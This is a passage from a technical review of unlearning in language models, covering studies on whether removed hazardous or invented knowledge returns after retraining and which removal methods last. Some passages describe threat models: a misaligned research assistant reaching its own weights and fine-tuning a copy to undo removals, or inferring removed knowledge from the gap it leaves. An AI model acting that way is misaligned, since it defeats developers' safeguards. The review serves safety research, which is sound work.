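| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Over 88% for every method |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that the subjects have little in common | Pretraining | Over 88% for every method |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | Over 88% for every method |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | Under 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers, still high for RMU |

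The last column compares the results with those of the original model after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the Years questions, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought the dates back. So the need to keep the model useful doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

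In an earlier version of the paper, retraining also recovered the birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment. Retraining then could not recover most of the birthdays after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, while the results for facts from pretraining stayed the same. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names affected the results so much.

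The new result looks close to real deletion. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. It scored at most 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. An unlearned model that recovers under 35% of the original model's accuracy must itself score under 35%, since the original can't score above 100%. With a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, a model in that range is hard to tell apart from one that never knew the birthdays.

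The test can detect birthdays that are hidden rather than deleted. Deeb and Roger checked this by fine-tuning only the first half of a model's layers until it got 98% of the birthdays right, then unlearning some of them by changing only the second half, so the information had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. They admit that the test could miss facts hidden one by one in different parts of a model, so a model that passes may still contain the knowledge.

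The correction weakens the evidence from experiments with invented facts, including those on TOFU's fictional authors, because researchers have to teach such facts by fine-tuning, and removal seems to work better on what a model learned that way. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference in models that handle images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones taught by fine-tuning. When they applied NPO with identical settings to both, scores on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while scores on the real ones fell much more slowly.

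Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning. A developer can always undo fine-tuning, without losing anything the model learned in pretraining, by going back to the earlier weights. But no earlier version of the model has everything from pretraining except one subject. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how knowledge overlaps, removing such a subject means losing some other knowledge too. Their result doesn't address whether the removed knowledge returns.

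The birthdays differ from the other datasets in being random as well as fine-tuned, so they might be easy to delete because each one is isolated from the model's other knowledge. Roger finds this plausible but doubts that it is the main reason. The exact year of a historical event is also quite isolated, so if isolation mattered most, the Years facts should have been harder to recover than the exam questions, but they were not.

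Tests on invented facts can still mislead, but only when the facts stay forgotten, because that is weak evidence that the method would remove knowledge from pretraining. If the facts come back, the method has only hidden them, and it will probably do no better with knowledge that is harder to remove. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, for example, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about TOFU's fictional authors in one of five languages, then trained them to answer that they did not know. Without any retraining, they shifted the models' activations along a single direction, computed from the difference between the models before and after unlearning. This recovered 50% of the removed knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

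### The gap left by a perfect cut

One objection to Deeb and Roger's test is that it may be too strict. Suppose everything about Harry Potter were deleted from a model and nothing else were changed. The deletion might leave a gap with a very particular shape, and a little training on the novels might then restore everything that was lost. The test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge had only been hidden.

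Roger replied that such a gap would not be reassuring. If a little fine-tuning can turn it into the missing knowledge, a person misusing the model might do the same, and a misaligned model might detect the gap and infer what is missing. He added that much depends on how the developer removes the knowledge. For instance, an editing tool might replace every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, but anyone who noticed could recover the facts by reversing the answers.

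The objection seems weak for isolated facts. If the outline of a gap reveals whether an event happened in 1975 or 1978, the weights still carry that information, and the definition rightly counts it as present. The objection is stronger for a connected subject like virology or hacking, where a model could infer much of the rest from a few examples. In that case the test would be wrong about what the removal did, but the developer would be no better off, because a small amount of research data could still fill the gap.

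### Overlapping updates

The simplest explanation of fast relearning is that training on new text happens to push the weights in a direction that also helps with the removed content. For one small training step,

change in loss on removed content ≈ −η · (g_new · g_removed)

Here the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, η is the size of the step, and each g is a gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step on the new text also improves the model's predictions of the removed content. If they are at right angles, the step doesn't affect those predictions. Gradient ascent and similar methods leave the removed answers very improbable, which makes their gradients large, so even a small overlap can greatly reduce the loss on those answers.

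*When Forgotten Facts Return* shows where the overlap comes from in knowledge graphs. The models in its experiments store each person or place as a row of numbers, and every fact about that person uses the same row. To forget where someone was born, an unlearning method moves the rows for the person and the town, which also damages true facts about both. Ordinary training then repairs the true facts by moving the rows back, and the forgotten birthplace returns with them. In a simplified linear version of the theory, the share of the unlearning edit that survives in a given direction is roughly

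σ / (λ + σ), with σ = 1 / (ηT)

where λ measures how strongly a movement in that direction affects the new training data, and T is the number of steps. When λ is nine times σ, a tenth of the edit survives. Longer training lowers σ, so less survives, but an edit in a direction that the new data never touch (λ = 0) stays in place however long the training lasts.

The graph experiments support this quite well. The team compared predicted and actual recovery for each fact, and an unlearning method designed around the prediction cut the excess return by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest existing method. But a fact in these models depends on only three rows, while a fact in a language model can depend on billions of weights, which makes the calculation much harder.

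A formula for a single training step can also poorly predict the result of a whole training run. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, predicts one-step recovery mainly from the alignment between artificial relearning examples and the forgotten class. It reports that one method had positive alignment for several classes but recovered little, while another recovered more with alignment close to zero. The gradients change as the weights do, so alignment at the first step doesn't determine the final result.

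### When forgetting has been too narrow

The theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* uses the same kind of overlap to describe how a model's behaviour changes. Applied to unlearning, let s be the probability that an answer does not reveal the removed knowledge. In the simplest version, a training step changes s in proportion to

s(1 − s) · [D − s·N₁ + (1 − s)·N₂]

D, the driving force, measures how much more the new data resemble answers without the knowledge than answers with it. The other two terms form the rebound force. N₁ measures the narrowness of the model's range of answers without the knowledge, and N₂ measures the same for answers with it. A model that always opens with the same word has a narrowness of 1 for the first word, while one that is equally likely to open with any of 100 words has a narrowness of 0.01.

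After successful unlearning, s is close to 1, so −N₁ dominates the rebound. Unless the new data have the opposite effect, the model moves back towards outputting the hidden knowledge, and it moves faster if it was trained to give one stock reply instead. The return is slow at first because of the factor s(1 − s), which is about 0.01 when s is 0.99 and 0.25 when s is 0.5.

The researchers tested two of the theory's predictions on safety training rather than on unlearning. First, they trained models to be safe using four datasets, which ranged from replies that followed a fixed template to replies in many styles. Models trained on the narrower replies lost their safety faster, even when the later data were general instructions unrelated to safety. Second, they trained models in one behaviour, reversed it until the scores were back near the starting point, and then trained the behaviour in again.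 The longer the first round lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This also held for the sentiment of film reviews and for misaligned answers, so a model can retain effects of earlier training that its ordinary behaviour does not show.

The paper's account of relearning excludes knowledge from pretraining, as well as RMU and other methods that act on activations. It also assumes fine-tuning on limited data, and its experiments test the direction of the effects but don't measure the forces. These limits are serious for research assistants, because the clearest cases of return involve pretraining knowledge, often after RMU. The theory does cover invented birthdays removed by gradient difference, but hardly any of those came back. This doesn't refute the theory, since a return depends on how strongly the new data are coupled to the removed answers, but it does mean the theory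 can't yet predict which knowledge will return.

### Shallow damage and deep damage

Which parts of the model the unlearning changes may matter more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief relearning restores the original score, and irreversible if the score stays low. They had Yi-6B, a small open model, unlearn scientific abstracts and public code over up to 100 successive requests, then relearn. With gradient ascent and 100 requests, the outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

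| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning and after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8, 80.8 | 14.4, 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1, 80.0 | 6.2, 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0, 2.1 | 0.0, 1.8 |

All the lost knowledge returned at the two lower rates. None returned at the highest rate, but the model had also lost its knowledge of the retain set. Xu and colleagues use "irreversible forgetting" only for lasting damage confined to the forget set, which gradient ascent did not produce in any of these runs.

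To check whether the knowledge had survived, Xu and colleagues compared the models' activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. In the reversible runs, the main directions of the activations stayed close to the original ones or returned to them. Training on retained text or on unrelated text restored these directions about as well as training on the forgotten text.

Their explanation treats unlearning as a set of changes E to the weights W of each layer. For two layers, and leaving out the nonlinear steps between them,

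(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) = W₂W₁ + E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁

The first term is the original model, the next two are the separate effects of changing each layer, and the last is their combined effect. When the changes are small and sit in a few layers, the combined terms are tiny and later training can easily cancel the separate effects. Large changes spread through many layers make the combined terms build up until the model's internal structure breaks down. This fits RMU, which changes only three layers and is easy to undo. It also fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that unlearning left the early layers mostly intact and acted in the later ones, which turn the model's internal representation into words. The argument doesn't establish how large a change has to be, so a developer couldn't use it to certify a removal.

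Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give a more precise account, but of accidental forgetting rather than deliberate unlearning. They trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned while the model was still training only on the new biographies, and then declined slowly and permanently.

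They reproduce this with a simple memory in which the internal code for each fact has a part common to all facts and a part of its own:

code = √α · common part + √(1 − α) · own part

Training on new facts moves the common part, so the model's internal states for all the old facts shift together, at a speed proportional to α. The shift favours the new answers and hides the facts in A, but leaves the differences between those facts nearly intact. Because the network rescales each state to a fixed length, a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Learning the new facts soon requires that part too, so training reverses the shift and the old facts reappear. The lasting decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulate throughout.

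Palit and colleagues tested this by intervening in the models. When they subtracted the common shift in the model trained on biographies, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between alignment and recovery. The TOFU book titles followed a similar pattern, returning after 30 steps of relearning and fading again by 60. If unlearning methods mostly produce a common shift, as RMU plausibly does by pushing all hazardous text towards one fixed direction, ordinary training would tend to reverse them. A lasting method would have to change each piece of knowledge separately.

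### A pull back towards pretraining

The theories so far explain why new data can undo a removal, but not why a model should tend to return to its original state in particular. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the amount of pretraining data creates such a tendency. They treat a model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose it has learned from a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, and a small one D₂, such as safety training, and that a little new data then disturbs it. Under their assumptions about how the data are distributed, the loss of compression follows

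(loss on D₂) / (loss on D₁) ~ |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor, where |D| is the size of a dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end: the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the text used for unlearning counts as the small dataset, and pretraining used a million times as much text, later training should wear away the unlearning far sooner than the knowledge underneath.

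Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on the outputs of an earlier or a later version. Going back was easier than going forward, as measured by training loss, in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). Second, they trained models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind of example lost that behaviour faster at first, as did larger models and models with more pretraining. Removed knowledge might therefore return faster in the large models that laboratories use for research, but the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

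Neither test involved unlearning, and the film-review data directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the quick reversal doesn't show that unrelated training would have the same effect. Still, the theory could explain the birthday results. It predicts that a model has little tendency to return to facts from a small fine-tuning set, because they rest on little data, and a strong tendency to return to dates that appeared throughout pretraining. It also implies that a model has no tendency to return to knowledge that a developer filtered out before pretraining.

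### Whether skills behave like facts

Deeb and Roger's test does not work for skills. It needs groups of facts that reveal nothing about one another, which they say are hard to construct for an ability like coding. They removed skill-based questions from WMDP, such as those asking which inputs make a piece of code return a certain value, because many relied on the same few facts.

Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn a collection of mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K fell from 80.1% to zero, then rose to 83.2% after relearning. On a harder test, it fell from 9.0% to zero and recovered only to 5.1%. After harsher unlearning, both scores stayed at zero. This looks like the pattern for facts, but a model that outputs gibberish after gradient ascent fails every mathematics problem whether or not it can still reason, so a score of zero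 may be weak evidence about the skill itself.

A skill is also harder to mark out than a fact. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) uses one dataset to define the skill to remove and another to define the skill to keep. If the aim were to remove hacking and keep debugging, the two datasets would overlap a great deal. Skills overlap inside the network too. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that, in networks trained on an artificial task with many subtasks, the subtasks were often spread over many components and entangled with one another, so one could not be removed cleanly.

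The overlap theory suggests that this entanglement would make skills return more easily than facts during research work. If a removal method damages components that hacking shares with debugging, training on research code will repair them, much as training on true facts repaired the rows in the knowledge graph. The shared-shift and layer theories are less clear. A skill that many components support might be hard to damage lastingly, but deep enough damage would also leave more to rebuild. A partial repair may not restore a working skill. If an intrusion takes ten steps and the model has regained 90% reliability on each, it will complete only about 35% of its attempts.

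A developer could instead keep the shared components and remove only what is specific to hacking, such as knowledge of particular exploits and of how to chain them together. That would do less harm to the assistant's research work. But it would leave the kind of gap that the Harry Potter objection describes, because the assistant would still have all the programming knowledge needed to fill it. A few security patches and crash reports in the research data might be enough for the assistant to relearn what was removed.

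## Removal methods designed to survive later training

Most unlearning fails because it changes a model in ways that further training tends to reverse. A developer who wants a removal to last through months of research work could look for changes that are harder to reverse, copy the model's permitted behaviour into a new network, or keep the material out of pretraining. The developer could also accept that the capability will return and remove it again after each update. Researchers have tried all of these with some success, but mostly to remove facts and only in small models.

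### Changes that are harder to undo

Several methods still edit a trained model but change how or where they edit it. Invariance training (ILU) is designed to keep a removal from being undone by later fine-tuning on other tasks. It made RMU more durable in the August 2026 experiment with school mathematics, but the model still regained more than half of the score it had lost.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has a similar aim. At each step of unlearning, it finds the small change to the weights that would most weaken the forgetting, then updates the model so that the forgetting would survive that change. This should leave the model in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect its outputs. However, flatness may protect the model only near its current weights, and months of further training could move a research assistant far from them.

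Later tests of SAM gave mixed results. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (*Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, 2026) found no improvement when they added SAM to their removal methods, though they note that it suits methods that update all of a model's weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) found that SAM's protection weakened considerably as they made the relearning stronger. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026) made the widest comparison, testing SAM against a new method of their own.

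Their method starts from an observation about activations. When a model reads the forget set, its activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along thousands of minor ones. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there but much less of it elsewhere. In a simplified model of training, they derive

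share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose relearning reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Over the same number of steps, it reverses about 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The formula implies that a hundred times as many steps would also reverse 95% of the minor change, and research training could easily be a hundred times longer than a relearning test. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor directions would stay hard to restore even then, because they mostly encode details specific to one passage, so the updates from different passages tend to cancel out. This fits Palit and colleagues' finding that lasting damage comes from small changes specific to each fact.

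The new method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which shifts the changes to the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's procedure. They held out a fifth of the facts and retrained the model for 100 passes on hazardous knowledge and 30 on dates of events. They smoothed the scores and reported the highest one reached during retraining.

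MCU did little on its own, lowering RMU's recovered fraction on cybersecurity only from 90% to 87%. It did much better when combined with MLP Breaking and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of a model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that seem to store most facts, away from their original values. CIR removes dominant directions from each weight update, whereas MCU removes them from the loss. The recovered fractions below are calculated from the published scores.

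| Removal method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 94% | 85% | 59% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 45% | 18% | 19% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 18% | 9% | 12% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU improved on CIR in all three subjects, while SAM gave the best result on cybersecurity but a worse one on dates. General knowledge scores stayed within about 1.5 points of the original model's in every row that includes CIR, so these models would still be usable, unlike the TAR models that Che and colleagues tested.

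The differences between the last two rows may be noise, because the held-out fifth contains only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions. The published results for SAM also seem to contain an error, since MLP Breaking with SAM but without CIR has exactly the same five figures for cybersecurity as for dates. The larger drop from the first row to the second is less likely to be noise, because it appears in all three subjects. However, the retraining text was only a few hundred short sentences, repeated many times. Research training would cover far more material, and none of these figures measure how well the removal would withstand it.

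Another approach is to control how far the unlearned model's weights end up from the original's. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training images. Training on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten images from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a model that had never seen those images stayed at 50%. The distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted how well a removal would hold, as did whether all the weights on a straight line between them also worked well. Presumably an unlearned model is harder to return to the original when the two are far apart and some of the weights between them work poorly. Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to build methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones, but they didn't test language models.

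A November 2026 method changes the shape of each update. Standard training rules scale the update to each weight separately. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, treat each matrix of weights as a whole. They write its gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, which separates the directions of change (U and V) from their strengths (Σ), and then drop the strengths:

new weights = old weights − η · UVᵀ

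where η is the step size. Every direction then gets an equally large change, so a few strong ones no longer dominate. If Xiao and colleagues are right that changes along dominant directions are the easiest to undo, this ought to help.

In a small test on TOFU, Choi and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how easily a short prompt could draw out the removed answers. The new updates left less to extract for each of three unlearning methods, and NPO with these updates stayed close to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. But TOFU is a weak test, because its facts come from fine-tuning, and such facts seem easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

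### Editing the vocabulary

Suslik and colleagues looked for knowledge in a language model's embeddings, which most removal methods leave unchanged. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into. The embedding of "Hogwarts" already contains a good deal of information about Harry Potter, which may make it easier for later training to restore the rest.

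Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into features that small groups of tokens share. It picks out the features that occur mainly in tokens from text about the chosen topic, has a language model check them, and subtracts them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ · (sum of the topic's features in that token)

where δ sets the strength of the edit. The edit touches at most 174 tokens per topic in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.14% of the vocabulary. The developer then combines it with a method that changes the model's other weights.

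Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 topics, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, in models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. They retrained each model on a small set of paragraphs about the removed topic. The original Llama model scored 84% on topic questions. After removal and retraining, it scored 70% with RMU alone and 47% with EMBER added, which means that retraining restored about 77% and 40% of the lost score, respectively. The most durable combination paired EMBER with a method that removes topic features directly from the MLP weights. With this combination, the model scored 29% after removal and 35% after retraining, regaining about 11% of the lost score.

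That combination also lowered accuracy on similar topics, from 92% to 76% on multiple-choice questions and from 79% to 56% when the model had to write its own answers. The edits can disrupt ordinary uses of a word too. After Suslik and colleagues removed the model's knowledge of Valentine's Day, it could still describe the scent of a rose, but it repeated itself in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

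This would be a serious problem for an assistant that writes code. "Hogwarts" has hardly any use outside Harry Potter, but hacking terms such as "buffer", "shell", "port" and "injection" are also used in ordinary programming. There may be few words that a developer could edit without making the assistant worse at programming.

### A new network that copies the unlearned one

The methods so far all start from weights that once contained the capability, which can make it easier to relearn even when it appears to be gone. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and an identical one on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

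They also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same outputs, a method called distillation. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Distillation apparently transfers a model's behavior but not the capabilities it could regain with a little more training.

Lee and colleagues replaced the English-only model with an unlearned one, since a developer who already had an English-only model wouldn't need to unlearn anything. They made the bilingual model unlearn Korean by one of three standard methods, including RMU, and trained a new network on its outputs. They did the same with a model that could do arithmetic, removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They then trained the new networks on the removed material for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and reported the worst case. The new networks relearned the material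 far more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models whose training data had never included it.

Korean and multiplication are skills, which makes this the most relevant test of lasting removal for a research assistant, but both have fairly clear boundaries. In another trial, the team removed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the result into a new network, which still relearned the ability easily. Stories with and without trees are very similar, so the unlearned model's outputs on permitted stories may have taught the new network much of what it needed to relearn the ability. Hacking and debugging could be just as hard to separate.

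The outcome also depends on how good the first removal was. In the arithmetic trial, RMU did worse than the other methods, leaving the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the removed operations. A method that makes the model maximally uncertain about forget-set answers left it with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the removed operations, and the removal was more durable after distillation.

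Distillation can't prevent new learning either. After 500 steps of training on multiplication and division, even a model with no earlier exposure to them got about half of the problems right.

Training a new network costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

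Here α sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 with β = 1 it is a freshly initialized network. More damage made the removal more durable but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

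Results on a more realistic model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, with α at 0.25, to remove WMDP knowledge. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but general knowledge dropped by almost 5%, and some other methods achieved an equally good trade-off between the two. The team suspects the results were weaker because the model was repaired too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. A large laboratory could afford to distil on more. Many laboratories already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost.

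### Never teaching the material

If a model never learned something, later training can't revive hidden knowledge of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far this protects a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all of the text, and others on a version without material on hazardous biology.

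A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of those terms. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

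The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best available unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on WikiText with the same settings left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. The WikiText result matters more for an assistant in training because it tests the effect of unrelated text.

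O'Brien and colleagues chose their tests more carefully than most. They found that a program could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and ran a second test in which the model never saw the choices together. Both tests cover only facts, though, and the team points out that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using tools. The models also had no training as chatbots or agents.

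The later training was also small by the standards of a large laboratory. Its 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the text the models originally learned from. Months of research training could involve far more text, although only a small part would concern the missing subject. A developer would have to filter this later data too, or the assistant could gradually learn what the first filter kept out.

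The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with the help of another language model, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the team both fine-tuned the model and showed it the abstract. The team sees a possible advantage for a company that controls access to its model, which could give the missing documents only to approved users. This would suit a laboratory where only some projects need security knowledge.

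They also tried planting false information, which is close to Roger's idea of teaching a model fake vulnerabilities. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed these into the last stage of training. This didn't work, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because any text about biology helps a model guess the answers to biology questions. The result suggests that convincing fakes are hard to produce in bulk, but it doesn't rule out Roger's version, in which the fakes are meant to help catch a misbehaving model.

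Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for virology. A research assistant can do most of its work without papers on dangerous viruses, but it can't learn to program without code, and a list of hacking terms would flag a lot of ordinary code and documentation. The developer also has to decide to filter before pretraining, so filtering can't help with an existing assistant.

### Removing the capability again

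If a removal is cheap enough, it doesn't have to last. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed a method called K-FADE that needs only a few large steps. Each step changes the weights by

change = η · G⁻¹ · g

where g is the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less probable, and η is the step size. G records how strongly each possible change to the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would disturb those outputs and enlarges the ones that would not. For a language model G is far too large to write out, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

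McKinney and colleagues took eight such steps on Zephyr-7B, using a single graphics processor. The WMDP biology score fell from 64.3% to 30.1% and the cybersecurity score from 44.7% to 27.7%, while the general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. The model's outputs on ordinary instructions changed about 40% less than under RMU.

When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 200 steps, with eight passages per step, it regained nearly all of its lost biology score, even when the passages came from harmless biology papers. K-FADE held up better than competing methods under fine-tuning on WikiText, which returned models treated with RMU and one other method to their original scores.

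That result makes it less likely that WikiText restored so little in Dang and colleagues' tests because it had been their retain set. WikiText was also the standard retain set for RMU on WMDP, yet it restored everything in McKinney and colleagues' test. The more important difference may be that Dang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, whereas McKinney and colleagues retrained the whole model. A laboratory that updates all of its assistant's weights should therefore expect more to return.

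McKinney and colleagues then tried putting the removal back without repeating it. They had stored the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, and they added it to the retrained model:

new weights = retrained weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Reapplying the stored update lowered the biology score again, even in a model just trained on part of the forget set. This restored only part of the original removal, but K-FADE's stored update worked better than those of the other two methods. A developer could apply it after every round of training with almost no extra work.

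The experiment covered only 200 steps of retraining. Over months of training, the weights would move much further from where they were when the developer calculated the update, and the update would probably fit them less well. The developer could then calculate a new one, which takes little work for a model of this size. The effect of dozens of rounds of removal and retraining on the assistant's other abilities is less clear. The assistant would also regain some of the skill between removals, so a developer who trains it on live work would need to remove the skill before deploying each new version.

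### An attacker with the weights and a developer in control

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning as the later training, and none involved a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Only Lee and colleagues removed abilities that are clearly skills.

| Method | What the researchers removed | Largest model (parameters) | Later training in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance training (ILU) | Hazardous biology | 8 billion | School mathematics |
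| Flat regions (SAM) | Hazardous knowledge, dates, Korean, arithmetic | 8 billion | Up to 100 passes over most of the removed facts |
| Minor components (MCU) | Hazardous knowledge, dates | 9 billion | Up to 100 passes over most of the removed facts |
| Weight-space regularisation | Training images | Image classifiers only | Retain set |
| Spectral updates | Invented authors | 3 billion | A tenth of the forget set |
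| Embedding edits (EMBER) | 18 topics | 8 billion | A small set of paragraphs on the topic |
| Distillation and UNDO | Korean, arithmetic, hazardous knowledge | 2 billion | 500 steps on the removed skill |
| Data filtering | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens |
| Stored update (K-FADE) | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 7 billion | 200 steps, then the update again |

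Most of the tests imitate an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights. The attacker picks training data close to the removed material, tries several settings and keeps whichever works best, and the developer can't respond. K-FADE fails by this standard, and McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

A laboratory training its own assistant is in a much better position because it chooses the data, isn't trying to bring hacking back, and keeps earlier versions of the model. After each update it can measure the removed skill, and if the score has risen, it can return to an earlier version, change the data or repeat the removal. A removal that survives only a few hundred steps of hostile training might be good enough if the laboratory checks often and can easily repeat it.

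A removal is in one respect harder to preserve through a laboratory's own training than against an attacker. Researchers test short bursts of training because an attacker wants a quick result, but a laboratory may train its assistant for far longer than the 10,000 steps in the longest of these tests. Checking behaviour alone is also not enough, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would have passed such a check by behaving as if it had never learned Korean. It would be better for the laboratory to briefly retrain a spare copy of the assistant on some hacking material and test it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did with facts, although nobody has yet worked out how to divide up a skill in this way. The laboratory would also need some tests that it never uses to tune the removal. Otherwise the removal could lower the score on one familiar set of questions and do little else.

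The laboratory's advantage depends on the assistant having no access to its own weights. A research assistant writes training code and runs experiments, so a misaligned one that could reach its weights might fine-tune a copy of itself, which would put it in the attacker's position. Repeated removal would then give almost no protection, because 200 training steps would undo it. Filtering would give much more, since the copy would have to learn the missing material from scratch.

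## Reinforcement learning on research tasks

In every test so far, researchers chose the text for the later training in advance. A research assistant would get much of its later training from reinforcement learning, in which it can learn only from its own actions. This could keep a removed capability from returning, because training can't reward a hacking technique that the model never uses. But if the model occasionally uses the technique and it increases the reward, training could bring it back quickly.

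### How scores change the weights

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, say 16, and a program scores each attempt, for instance giving 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If half succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

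Training applies an attempt's advantage to every word in it. If a successful attempt at fixing a data pipeline included a pointless scan of the local network, training would also make the scan slightly more likely. Over many attempts this mostly averages out, because pointless steps appear in failures too, so only steps that raise the score become steadily more likely.

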